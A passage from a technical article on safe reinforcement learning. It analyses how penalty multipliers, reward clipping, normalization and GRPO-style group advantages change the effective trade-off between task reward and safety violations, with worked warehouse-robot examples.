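Part (i) is the half that a designer needs, and the argument for it is the same comparison of a range with a gap.

### Experiments with a learned penalty

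In practice, the agent estimates a penalty from its own value function while it learns the task, instead of computing D and C. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared this estimate with the fixed penalties they had tried in the lava grid world. Large fixed penalties slowed training, while small ones led to policies that walked into the lava and so ended the episode early. The learned penalty balanced failures and training time well.

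They then made the floor slippery, so that a random move replaced the agent's choice with a probability that ranged from 0 to 0.5. Without slipping, a fairly small learned penalty kept failures to a minimum. With more slipping, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. Failures still increased, because the agent started next to the lava and could not always avoid it. The experiment shows that the algorithm raises its penalty when chance plays a larger part, as it should, but doesn't measure the smallest penalty that would have worked at each level of slipping.

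The harder test used a simulated robot in a continuous environment from Safety Gym, where it had to reach a goal without touching hazards. All the comparison methods, including two constrained algorithms with a violation budget of zero, earned high returns but had a relatively high failure rate. Their short episodes suggest that they headed straight for the goal and often crashed. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned less, because the task rewarded every movement toward the goal and detours sacrificed some of that reward.

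These results cover only violations that end the episode and assume that all unsafe states are equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note both limits and describe the resulting policies as very risk-averse.

A successor paper, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), simplifies the method further. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. This adds no setting for the designer to tune, and it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm because it changes only the rewards the agent receives. The paper reports that agents learned safe policies in high-dimensional continuous control tasks.

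The rule uses the task-value range but does not divide it by the safety gap. In the three-route warehouse, a penalty equal to the range of 100 sends the robot through the loading bay, and the needed multiplier is 2,000. The learned penalty can rise above 100, however, because penalties also enter the value estimates. If the robot reaches a state in which a collision on the next step is certain, the estimated value of that state falls toward minus the current penalty. This widens the range between the highest and lowest values, which makes the next penalty larger. How far the penalty rises depends on which states the robot visits, so the experiments are evidence that the rule often produces a large enough penalty, but the range-over-gap argument does not guarantee it.

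### Choosing a speed

Both the Minmax formula and the range-over-gap rule divide by the smallest difference in risk, which may not exist in a continuous environment.

Suppose the robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 10 for a single trip. It earns v units of task reward whether or not it collides, and its collision chance is k · v². The weighted sum is

J(v) = v − w · k · v²

Its derivative, 1 − 2kwv, is zero at

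v = 1/(2kw)

and the weighted sum is highest there, provided the robot can go that fast. Raising w lowers this speed, but no finite w brings it to zero. Strict priority demands exactly v = 0, the only speed without risk, so the needed multiplier does not exist.

If the collision chance is k · v instead, the weighted sum is v · (1 − kw). When w is above 1/k, every positive speed has a negative score, so the robot stays at exactly zero, and when w is below 1/k, it goes as fast as it can. The table compares the two cases for k = 0.01.

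| Multiplier w | Best speed if the risk is 0.01v² | Collision chance at that speed | Best speed if the risk is 0.01v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.25% | Any speed (all tie) |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0025% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.000025% | 0 |

The two risk curves have different slopes at the safe point, v = 0. When the robot speeds up slightly from a standstill, its reward rises at a rate of 1. The linear risk rises at a rate of k, so a penalty above 1/k outweighs the gain. The quadratic risk has a slope of zero there, so under any finite penalty, a small enough increase in speed adds more reward than the penalty removes.

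The ratio of reward gained to risk added, which determined the needed multiplier for a finite list of policies, gives the same answer. For the linear risk, it is 1/k at every speed. For the quadratic risk, it is 1/(kv), which grows without limit as v approaches zero.

A positive slope at the safe point is enough to rule out small departures from it, but the designer must check large ones too. If the risk is 0.01 times the square root of v, it rises steeply at first and then flattens. The ratio of v to the risk is then 100 times the square root of v, which is highest at the top speed of 10, so the needed multiplier is about 316.

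Flat risk curves are fairly common. Suppose the robot drives down a corridor and is safest in the middle, with risk rising smoothly toward either wall. The slope of a smooth curve is zero at such a low point, so if driving closer to the inside wall saves even a little time, the line that optimizes the weighted sum is slightly off center for every finite w. A finite multiplier can give the exact safest choice if the risk curve has a kink there, or if the safest choice lies at the end of the allowed range and the risk rises from it at a positive rate.

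Restricting the robot to a list of speeds restores a finite multiplier. With speeds in steps of 0.1, the slowest positive speed has a ratio of 1/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000, so any w above 1,000 makes the robot stand still. With steps of 0.001, w must exceed 100,000. The needed multiplier therefore depends on how finely the designer divided the range of speeds, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the robot is.

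Violations still become rarer as w grows. In the quadratic case, the collision chance at the best speed is 1/(4kw²), so a multiplier ten times as large cuts it by a factor of 100. At w = 10,000, the robot collides on one trip in 4 million. The decline is slower with flatter curves. If the risk is proportional to v³, a tenfold increase in w cuts the collision chance by a factor of about 32. In all these cases, the robot's behavior gets closer to strict priority but never reaches it.

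### Why every finite multiplier leaves some risk acceptable

As with the warehouse routes, a gain of g units under a weighted sum justifies any added collision chance below g/w. Under strict priority, which violates the continuity axiom, no gain justifies any added chance. In the speed example, the gain is v and the added chance is kv², so the weighted sum justifies every speed below 1/(kw).

An infinite multiplier does not solve the problem. Any policy with a positive chance of a collision would score minus infinity, so the main aisle, at 1%, would tie with the loading bay, at 3%. If the robot could not avoid all risk, every policy would tie. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, gives two ways to describe a requirement of no failures at all: infinite costs, or a violation budget of exactly zero.

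The alternative is the ordered list of utilities from Hausner's 1954 theorem, published in "Multidimensional Utilities". *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* credits Hausner and Thrall with starting this line of work. "Non-Archimedean" means that no multiple of a lower-ranked good, however large, adds up to a higher-ranked one. Blume et al., in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, describe the entries as expected utilities, so averaging over chance works as usual within each entry. For the warehouse, the list is (−C, R), where C is the expected safety cost and R is the expected task reward, and no number converts one entry into the other.

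*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* explains the levels of the list by sorting preference intervals, the gaps between a better prospect and a worse one, into classes. In the warehouse, the gap between earning 40 and earning 60 belongs to a lower class than the gap between a safe trip and a collision.

A single number that never ranks a less safe gamble above a safer one would have to ignore the task. If it scored 60 units even slightly higher than 40, some tiny chance of a collision would be worth taking for the extra 20. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* interprets indifference in the standard single-number theory similarly: two options can score the same because the difference between them isn't worth any loss in the likelihood of something more important. An agent trained on a score that ignores the task would be as safe as possible but would have no reason to prefer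 delivering to standing still.

### Whether tiny risks deserve priority

One reply is that such risks are acceptable, so the weighted sum is better than strict priority, which rules them out. At w = 10,000, the robot in the speed example collides on one trip in 4 million, and many designers would consider the problem solved.

Philosophers have debated the same question about moral theories that give some considerations absolute priority over others. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that such theories risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when it is uncertain whether the higher consideration applies. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) reports a related argument by Shelly Kagan that either all risks of violating a moral constraint are wrong, or none are, or only those above some arbitrary threshold are.

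A robot faces the same choices. If safety takes priority only when harm is certain, it almost never matters, because hardly any action makes a collision certain. If safety takes priority whenever there is any chance of harm, it can stop the robot from doing anything useful. Suppose the robot is waiting to cross a busy aisle. It is certain to collide if it sets off at once, and each second of waiting halves the chance. A prompt delivery is worth 60 units and loses 1 unit for each second of delay. Under strict priority, the robot never crosses, because the chance of a collision is never zero. Under a weighted sum, it waits 9 seconds at w = 1,000 and 19 seconds at w = 1,000,000. After 19 seconds, the chance of a collision is about 1 in 524,000.

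The remaining option is to ignore risks below some cutoff. If the cutoff applies to the difference in risk between two options, the robot's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three routes have collision chances of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 in 100,000 and task values of 40, 50 and 60, and the robot ignores differences in collision chance below 1 in 100,000. The second route then beats the first on task value, and the third beats the second. But the first beats the third on safety, so no route is best.

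A cutoff on each trip's total risk avoids the cycle, but the risks add up across trips. A robot that makes 100 trips a day, each with a collision chance of 1 in 100,000, has about a 31% chance of at least one collision in a year. Whether the robot may operate therefore depends on whether the designer applies the cutoff to each trip or to the whole year.

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends priorities against this kind of criticism and argues that they can give satisfactory guidance under risk, using tools from decision theory. The later thesis keeps the usual axioms of expected utility but allows violations of continuity, so a theory can forbid certain trade-offs. This answers the charge that strict priority is incoherent, and Hausner's theorem supports the answer, but it doesn't mean that a warehouse robot must use strict priority.

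A designer who accepts a one-in-4-million risk for the reward it brings wants an exchange rate between risk and reward, which a weighted sum provides. If the designer will accept risk only up to some total, they need a risk budget, which a fixed penalty enforces poorly.

### Why a penalty cannot hold the agent to a risk budget

Massiani and colleagues show the problem with a small example. An agent has a safe action, which earns nothing, and an unsafe action, which earns 1 unit and leads to failure one step later. The agent may choose at random, taking the unsafe action with probability θ. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designer allows a discounted risk of at most 0.01. Since the discounted risk is 0.1 · θ, the best policy within this limit has θ = 0.1.

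The designer now drops the budget and charges a penalty p for failure. The objective becomes

0.1 · θ · (1 − 0.1 · p)

The best policy always takes the unsafe action when p is below 10, because the bracket is positive, and never takes it when p is above 10, because the bracket is negative. At p = 10 the bracket is zero, so every value of θ from 0 to 1 scores the same. The policy that fits the budget is optimal only at this penalty, where a policy that always fails is also optimal, so the learning algorithm can't use the reward to choose between them.

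The penalized objective doesn't include the budget. If the budget were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the best θ would be 0.5, but the penalty that makes it optimal would still be 10.

The warehouse has the same structure. Suppose the designer allows a collision chance of up to 2%, and the robot may randomize between routes. It does best by taking the main aisle on half its trips and the loading bay on the other half, for a collision chance of exactly 2% and a task value of 65. The two routes tie at a multiplier of 10/0.02 = 500, where both score 55. Every mixture of the two also scores 55, with collision chances from 1% to 3%. If the multiplier is slightly below 500, the robot always takes the loading bay and exceeds the 2% limit, while if it is slightly above, the robot always takes the main aisle and uses only half of the allowed collision chance.

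This behavior is consistent with the theory of constrained decision processes, which guarantees that a suitable penalty exists. Under this guarantee, known as strong duality, at least one optimal policy for the penalized problem also solves the budgeted one, but the other optimal policies may not. Massiani and colleagues trace the difficulty to randomness in the policy. The best policy within a budget often has to mix a safe action with an unsafe one, while an agent that maximizes a single reward can mix them without losing reward only when they are worth exactly the same.

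In a system without chance events, a budget of zero removes this difficulty, and every penalty above the threshold in Massiani and colleagues' Theorem 2 works. The agent only has to stay among the states from which it can avoid failure forever. Within those states it faces an ordinary single-reward problem, so it does not need to randomize.

With chance events, there may be no such states. Massiani and colleagues expect their results to carry over to uncertain systems if the agent can still avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If it cannot, they recommend a different definition of safety, such as a risk budget, and expect penalties to harm performance on the task. In the robot example, crossing always carries some risk, so each increase in w makes the robot wait longer, and at a large enough w it gives up the delivery.

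## What clipping and normalization do to the penalty

So far we have assumed that the agent learns from the weighted sum exactly as the designer wrote it. But neural networks learn poorly when they have to predict very large or very small quantities, so most training software clips, divides or compresses rewards before the learning algorithm receives them. Some of these steps preserve the ranking of policies, while others change the effective exchange rate, which is the amount of task reward that offsets one violation in the signal the learner receives.

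Suppose the robot receives −1,000 for a collision and 1 for a fully productive step. The table shows what each of six processing steps does to both numbers. In the formulas, r is the reward and x is its absolute value.

| Step | Formula | Collision | Productive step | Effective exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.001 | 0.001 · r | −1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Clip to between −1 and 1 | max(−1, min(1, r)) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
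| Divide by a running standard deviation of 50, then clip at 10 | max(−10, min(10, r/50)) | −10 | 0.02 | 500 |
| Limit returns to between −10 and 10 | max(−10, min(10, return)) | −10 | 1 | 10 |
| Signed square root | √(x + 1) − 1, with the sign of r | −30.6 | 0.414 | 74 |
| Symlog | ln(x + 1), with the sign of r | −6.91 | 0.693 | 10 |

### Scaling and shifting the whole sum

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c changes each policy's weighted sum from J to c · J, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

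Reward scale can determine whether an agent learns anything. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports an experiment on Catch, a simple game, with a standard algorithm called A2C and 12 random seeds per setting. A2C scored 0.993 at the original reward scale, 0.002 when every reward was multiplied by 1,000, and 0.008, close to random play, when every reward was divided by 1,000. The best policy was the same in all three cases. Libraries rescale rewards because of results like these.

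Adding a constant to every reward matters more when a collision ends the episode. If the software subtracts the average reward, say 0.5, from every step, it penalizes each step without a collision. At a discount factor of 0.99, this raises the multiplier needed for the job that wears out the brakes by 50. The developers of lagom, a reinforcement learning library, divide rewards by their running standard deviation but do not subtract the mean, because that would alter the shape of the reward and might degrade performance.

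### Clipping

DeepMind's DQN, which learned to play dozens of Atari games in 2015, clipped each reward to between −1 and 1. Scores differ widely from game to game, and clipping let DeepMind use the same training settings for all of them. Under this rule, a collision cancels one step of task reward, and every multiplier w above 1 has the same effect as a multiplier of 1. In the three-route warehouse, the loading bay then scores 70 − 0.03 = 69.97 and the long way round scores 40, whether w is 5,000 or 5 million.

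Clipping leaves the exchange rate unchanged if the software clips the task reward and the safety cost separately and applies w afterwards. The rate also stays the same if the designer divides the whole sum by 1,000 before clipping, so that the penalty just fits inside the limit. But a productive step then earns a reward of only 0.001, and A2C learned nothing on Catch with rewards of that size.

### Dividing by a running standard deviation

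A gentler approach estimates the typical size of returns during training and divides every reward by it. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms, does this in a component called VecNormalize, which also clips the result. With a running standard deviation σ and a clipping limit L, the reward becomes

max(−L, min(L, r/σ))

(The software adds a tiny constant to the variance to prevent division by zero.) The division is harmless by itself, since it scales the penalty and the task reward alike. The clipping does the damage. In the designer's original units, it cuts the penalty off at L · σ, so as long as ordinary task rewards stay below the limit,

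effective exchange rate = min(w, L · σ)

With L = 10 and σ = 50, that is 500, whether w is 1,000 or 1 million.

The deviation σ depends on how often the robot collides. Suppose collisions have occurred on a share q of all steps, and returns from task rewards alone have a standard deviation of 20. Then σ is roughly √(20² + q · w²). With w = 1,000 and a collision on one step in 100, σ is about 102 and the penalty is not clipped. At one step in 1,000, σ falls to 37 and the exchange rate to 374. At one in 10,000, the exchange rate is 224. The penalty weakens as the robot becomes safer, and as q approaches zero, the exchange rate approaches 200 for any w above 200.

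This can keep a robot from ever settling on the safest route. In the warehouse, w = 5,000 is in theory large enough to make the robot prefer that route, which is the long way round. Suppose each trip takes 100 steps and the statistics reflect the robot's current route. In the loading bay, the robot collides on 0.03% of steps, so σ is 89 and the exchange rate is 889, which makes the main aisle the better choice. In the main aisle, it collides on 0.01% of steps, so σ drops to 54 and the exchange rate to 539. The main aisle is still the best of the three routes at that rate, so the robot stays there. If it took the long way round for a while, the exchange rate would fall toward 200, and the loading bay would look best.

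Gymnasium, a library of training environments, has a similar component that keeps the variance of rewards roughly fixed. The designer can freeze its running statistics, and without clipping, every reward is then scaled by the same constant.

### Limits on the value range

Some algorithms learn the whole distribution of returns instead of its average. In categorical value learning, the network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns, for example 51 values evenly spaced from −10 to 10. The network often trains more stably this way than when it predicts one unbounded number. But the algorithm treats any return below −10 as −10, so a collision that should count as −1,000 counts as only −10.

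The ceiling of 10 is also too low for the warehouse routes. Their task values are 40, 60 and 70, so the agent could not tell them apart. The designer has to choose a range that covers both the penalty and the task value, such as −1,000 to 100. With 51 entries, neighbors are 22 units apart. The agent can still represent a difference of 1 unit by shifting 1/22 of the probability from one entry to the next, but the network must learn that shift accurately.

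### Compressing rewards and compressing predictions

Compression functions shrink large numbers more than small ones, which lets one algorithm handle rewards of very different sizes. When applied to the rewards themselves, they change the exchange rate, as the last two rows of the table show. A designer could try to compensate by raising w, but to get an effective rate of 1,000 under the signed square root, w must be about 172,000. Under symlog, w must satisfy ln(w + 1) = 1,000 · ln 2, which gives 2^1,000 − 1, a number with 302 digits.

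The same functions do much less harm if the algorithm compresses only the network's prediction targets and inverts the compression before using the predictions. DreamerV3, an agent that learns by imagining future events, uses symlog this way. Its network learns to predict −6.91 for a return of −1,000, and the agent converts that prediction back to −1,000 before comparing actions, so the exchange rate remains 1,000.

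Inverting the compression recovers individual returns exactly, but not necessarily their average. Suppose an action leads to a collision 1% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, so its true value is −10. A network that predicts the average of the compressed returns would output −0.069, and inverting this gives −0.07, so the risk almost disappears from the estimate. To avoid this, the agent can predict probabilities for a list of compressed returns, convert each return back to its original size, and then average them using those probabilities.

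PopArt, from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), takes another route and can replace reward clipping in DQN. The network predicts a normalized value n, and the agent recovers the real value as σ · n + μ, where μ and σ are a running mean and standard deviation of the targets. Whenever these statistics change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that the recovered values stay the same. If the last layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, the new weights and offset are

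W′ = (σ/σ′) · W and b′ = (σ · b + μ − μ′)/σ′

When PopArt updates its mean and standard deviation to μ′ and σ′, it also adjusts the network's normalized output n so that σ′ · n + μ′ equals the old prediction. Subtracting the mean does no harm, because PopArt subtracts it from the values of all actions and adds it back, instead of changing the reward at each step. This preserves the designer's ratio of 1,000 to 1. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) kept σ between 0.0001 and 1 million to prevent numerical problems, a range wide enough for most penalties.

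In the Catch experiment, A2C with PopArt scored 0.996 when every reward was 1,000 times too large, while plain A2C failed. Both failed when rewards were 1,000 times too small. The experiment scaled all rewards equally, so it is evidence that PopArt handles large rewards, but it does not test a large penalty mixed with small task rewards. In that mixture, σ is large and the task reward becomes a tiny part of what the network predicts.

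### Group normalization cancels the multiplier

Many language models now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, and a program or another model scores each one. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response, a number that determines how strongly training makes the response more likely, if positive, or less likely, if negative:

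advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Comparing responses to the same prompt replaces the separate value network that other methods need, and the division keeps updates similar in size across prompts.

Suppose all G responses earn the same task reward a, but one also commits a violation, such as revealing private data. Its total reward is a − w.

- The group mean is a − w/G.
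- The violator lies w(G − 1)/G below the mean, and every other response lies w/G above it.
- The standard deviation is w√(G − 1)/G.

If the rewards in a group of G responses differ only by a penalty w on one violator, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels w. The violator's advantage is −√(G − 1), and every other response has an advantage of 1/√(G − 1). For G = 8, these are −2.65 and 0.38, whether the penalty is 1 or 1 million. Some implementations calculate the standard deviation with a divisor of G − 1 instead of G, which makes the violator's advantage −2.47.

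After normalization, a lone wrong answer among eight gets −2.65, and so does a lone response that misses a bonus of 0.01. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si et al., 2026) gives an example, using G − 1 as the divisor in the standard deviation, in which a trivial flaw in one group is penalized more than a wrong answer in another. If eight correct answers differ only in that one has a slightly lower length score, that answer gets −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, where the wrong answers also lose their length score, each wrong answer gets −1.87.

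The effective exchange rate is the gap in advantage that a violation creates, divided by the gap that a right answer creates. In the group with one violator, the gap is 2.65 + 0.38, or about 3.0. In a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, it is 2. One violation therefore counts for about 1.5 right answers, even though the designer may have set the multiplier to 1,000.

The result is different when answers in a single group vary in both correctness and violations. The next table shows a group with four right and four wrong answers, where one of the right answers contains a violation.

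| Multiplier w | Right and safe | Wrong and safe | Right, with a violation | Gain from a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −2.62 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.380 | 0.377 | −2.65 | 0.003 |

Raising w from 10 to 1,000 barely changes the violating response's advantage and mostly erases the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers among the safe responses. The exchange rate within the group is still 1,000, but GRPO produces it by shrinking the task signal instead of enlarging the penalty.

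Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found the same cancellation with a reward that was meant to be tiny. Language-model agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, with a reward of 10 for success. Wang added a reward for correctly predicting the next observation, with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the variation in reward came from this term, and normalization scaled it up despite its small coefficient. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, respectively. They exceed 2.65 because the software pooled up to 200 steps per group, which permits advantages up to about 14. All three agents learned to stay in predictable situations and ended with success rates of 1% or less.

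Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to that of the agent trained without the extra reward. Wang's paper is a preprint by a single independent author, but the cancellation follows from the algebra, and the sweep results fit it closely.

### Most groups contain no violation

The penalty affects training only in groups where a violation occurs. If each response has a 0.001 chance of a violation, a group of eight contains none with probability 0.999^8, or 99.2%. In those groups, only the task reward affects training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent when all its rewards are equal, since every advantage is then zero. With success rate p and group size G, a group is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math,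 a collection of over 200,000 math problems. Safety violations in a well-behaved model are far rarer than wrong answers in math, so the safety penalty has no effect in a much larger share of groups.

Without the division, a large w compensates for the rarity of violations, because the few groups that contain one produce very large updates. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, a yes-or-no reward with k successes in a group of G responses gives a GRPO update of size √(k(G − k))/G times the contrast between good and bad responses. Without the division, the factor √(k(G − k))/G is squared, and for a penalty the update is also multiplied by w.

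Suppose the contrasts are equally large and the task splits every group evenly. At a violation rate of 0.001, the penalty contributes 0.0026 under GRPO, averaged over all groups, and the task contributes 0.5, about 190 times as much. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, a penalty of 1,000 contributes 0.87 and the task contributes 0.25.

Larger groups help somewhat. With 64 responses per prompt, a lone violator has an advantage of −7.9, and the share of groups without a violation falls to 93.8%. Both numbers depend on the group size and the violation rate, not on w.

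Normalizing over the whole batch, instead of each group, replaces G in the formula with the number of responses in the batch. A lone violator among 4,096 responses then gets −64 if w is large. The ratio between penalty and task reward stays the same within the batch because both are divided by the same standard deviation. But a violation shrinks the task signal throughout its batch, and the next batch without one restores it, so the exchange rate across batches again has a limit that increasing w cannot raise. *TRiMS* (2026), on shortening the reasoning of language models, adopted the batch deviation because rare successes in a group had produced excessively large advantages and unstable training.

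### Normalizing several rewards together or apart

If normalization after the sum cancels the multiplier, a natural remedy is to normalize each reward separately and apply the weights afterwards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed this for language models with several rewards. For each response, GDPO computes

A = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + …

where each z is one reward after subtracting its group mean and dividing by its group standard deviation. It then normalizes the totals once more over the whole batch.

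Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between GRPO and GDPO with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO assigns the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO assigns 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

Under GDPO, the weight w on a safety penalty still affects the total. In the eight-response group with one violator and an even split on the task, a violation lowers the total by 3.02 · w and a right answer raises it by 2, so the exchange rate is about 1.5 · w. This rate can differ from the one the designer chose because it depends on how many responses in the group violate or fail. If four of the eight responses violate, it is w. The last normalization creates a new imbalance. With w = 1,000 and 512 groups of eight, about four groups contain a violation, and they increase the batch's standard deviation so much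 that the advantage of a right answer falls from about 1 to about 0.01.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with moderate weights. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% and 76.3%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller, at 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points.

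A second experiment concerns priority more directly. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments), with one reward for correctness and one for length. The length reward was much easier to earn. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses ran over the limit under either method, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

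The researchers then granted the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a hard math competition, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Normalizing the rewards separately made the weights matter, but not enough to enforce the priority. Making the length reward conditional on correctness expressed that priority better than a weight did.

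*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes separate normalization as a setting in TRL, a library for training language models, so designers can use it without writing their own algorithm.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the distortion that arises when the sum comes first. Normalizing the weighted sum has the same effect as normalizing each part and then multiplying its weight by

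standard deviation of that part / standard deviation of the weighted sum

The denominator used in normalization contains all the weights, so changing one changes the influence of every part of the reward. As w grows, the penalty's effective weight approaches 1 and the task's approaches zero. *Two is better than one* (2026) traced a decline in math accuracy to the same normalization, which had suppressed the reward that varied less.

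Girgis and colleagues compared normalizing before and after summing, while an algorithm adjusted the weights to meet violation limits. In a grid world with lava and a battery that ran down, normalizing the sum made the effective penalties larger and noisier than the learned weights. At one point, it reversed the order of importance that the learned weights gave to reaching the goal and avoiding lava. The agent stayed well below the permitted 1% of violations, so the distortion can also make an agent more cautious than the designer asked for.

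In a driving simulation, the algorithm put nearly all the weight on staying within the drivable area, yet compliance remained below its target while the car's progress along the route kept increasing. On a test of real driving scenes, compliance was 88.7% when the researchers normalized the sum and 92.8% when they normalized its parts, both below the 99% target.

Normalizing each reward separately does not make up for the rarity of violations. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measure a reward's total influence on a batch by the sum of its squared advantages. Under GDPO with equal weights, this sum is proportional to the share of groups in which the reward varies. They correct for this by weighting each reward by √(π_max/π), where π is its share and π_max is the largest share for any reward. If the violation rate is 0.001 and the model solves the task half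 the time, the penalty varies in 0.8% of groups and the task reward in 99.2%, so the penalty's weight is about 11.

In the tool-calling task, the correction brought the format reward to 0.8 in 14 to 15 training steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. It has drawbacks as a safety measure because it aims to give objectives equal influence rather than put one first, and its weight returns to 1 if a batch contains no violation. The version that Zheng and colleagues recommend amplifies only positive advantages. In a group with one violator, it would strengthen the small credit for the seven safe responses and leave the violator's advantage at −2.65.

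### Leaving out the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this as Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, for a reason unrelated to safety. Dividing gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, since their rewards vary little. Without the division, a lone violator among eight has an advantage of −7w/8, or −875 at w = 1,000, and a right answer is worth 1 unit more than a wrong one in every group. Subtracting the mean is harmless here because it shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, the result differs only by a constant factor from comparing each response with the average of the others.

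Omitting the division preserves the designer's exchange rate, even a badly chosen one. In the tool-calling experiment, GRPO without the division reached about the same correctness reward in training as GDPO, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0% for following the required format. This may be because the correctness reward could vary by 6 units and the format reward by only 1, although the NVIDIA researchers attribute the failure to instability.

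Other results are mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both quality and diversity when a learned model supplied noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. Leng and colleagues also left out the division when training a model on a mixture of math, code, writing and instruction following. Each task had a primary reward and a length reward that counted in full only if the response passed on the primary reward. On math, their model scored more than six points below one trained without the length rewards. The length reward still ranked the correct answers against one another, which competed with learning to solve the problems.

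None of these language-model experiments used a penalty of 1,000, but *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tested penalty weights from 100 to 1,000 with a variant of GRPO for control problems. At 100, the penalty was too weak for the policy to learn the constraint, and at 1,000, it made the updates so variable that training became unstable. The policy met the constraint most often at a weight of 350. The sweep used a single random seed, so the best value is uncertain, but the instability at 1,000 is what a rare, very large penalty should produce.

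Leng and colleagues' method, CONCUR, builds a ranking into the normalization. It normalizes each reward separately, then changes the length scores as little as possible so that no response with a higher primary reward has a lower length score. When all responses have the top primary score, its default version ignores the length reward. On each of three models, it beat GDPO by an average of more than four points over 15 benchmarks.

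If the primary reward controls all the others in this way, the total score can never reverse the primary order within a group, however small the difference in primary reward. This guarantee doesn't depend on a multiplier, but it applies only to the responses in one group. Leng and colleagues point out that it does not constrain the policy's expected primary reward after an update. With safety as the primary reward and a violation rate of 0.001, 99.2% of groups would still contain no safety differences to rank.

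## Errors in learned values and rarely seen penalties

Even if the software passes the penalty to the learning algorithm unchanged, the agent still has to estimate the value of each action from experience, usually with a neural network. Each estimate has an approximation error, which is the difference between the action's learned value and its true value. A larger multiplier widens the range of values the network has to fit and makes each rare collision a more extreme data point.

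### How accurate the values must be

With w = 1,000,000, values run from about −1,000,000 for a certain collision to 100 for the best possible task performance. Suppose two safe actions have task values of 50.0 and 50.1. The agent is sure to rank them correctly only if each estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, which is about 5 parts in 100 million of the full range. An error of one part in 10,000 of the full range would be about 100 units, as large as the whole range of task values.

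The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. An error smaller than half the gap cannot change which action looks best. In the three-route warehouse, the gap between the long way round and the main aisle is 0.01 · w − 20. The table shows how large an error the agent can tolerate when comparing these two routes, and when comparing two safe actions that differ by 0.1 in task value.

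| Multiplier w | Gap between the two routes | Tolerable error for the routes, as a share of w | Tolerable error for the safe actions, as a share of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 1 | 0.024% | 0.0024% |
| 5,000 | 30 | 0.30% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 980 | 0.49% | 0.00005% |
| 1,000,000 | 9,980 | 0.50% | 0.000005% |

When the multiplier w is just above the needed 2,000, a slight error can send the robot down the main aisle. Raising w to 5,000 makes the safety ranking about 12 times as tolerant of error. Raising it from there to 1 million less than doubles that tolerance, which can never exceed half the difference in collision chance. The same increase means that choosing correctly between safe actions requires 200 times the accuracy. If errors grow in proportion to w, a very large multiplier therefore adds little safety and leaves the robot unable to do the task well.

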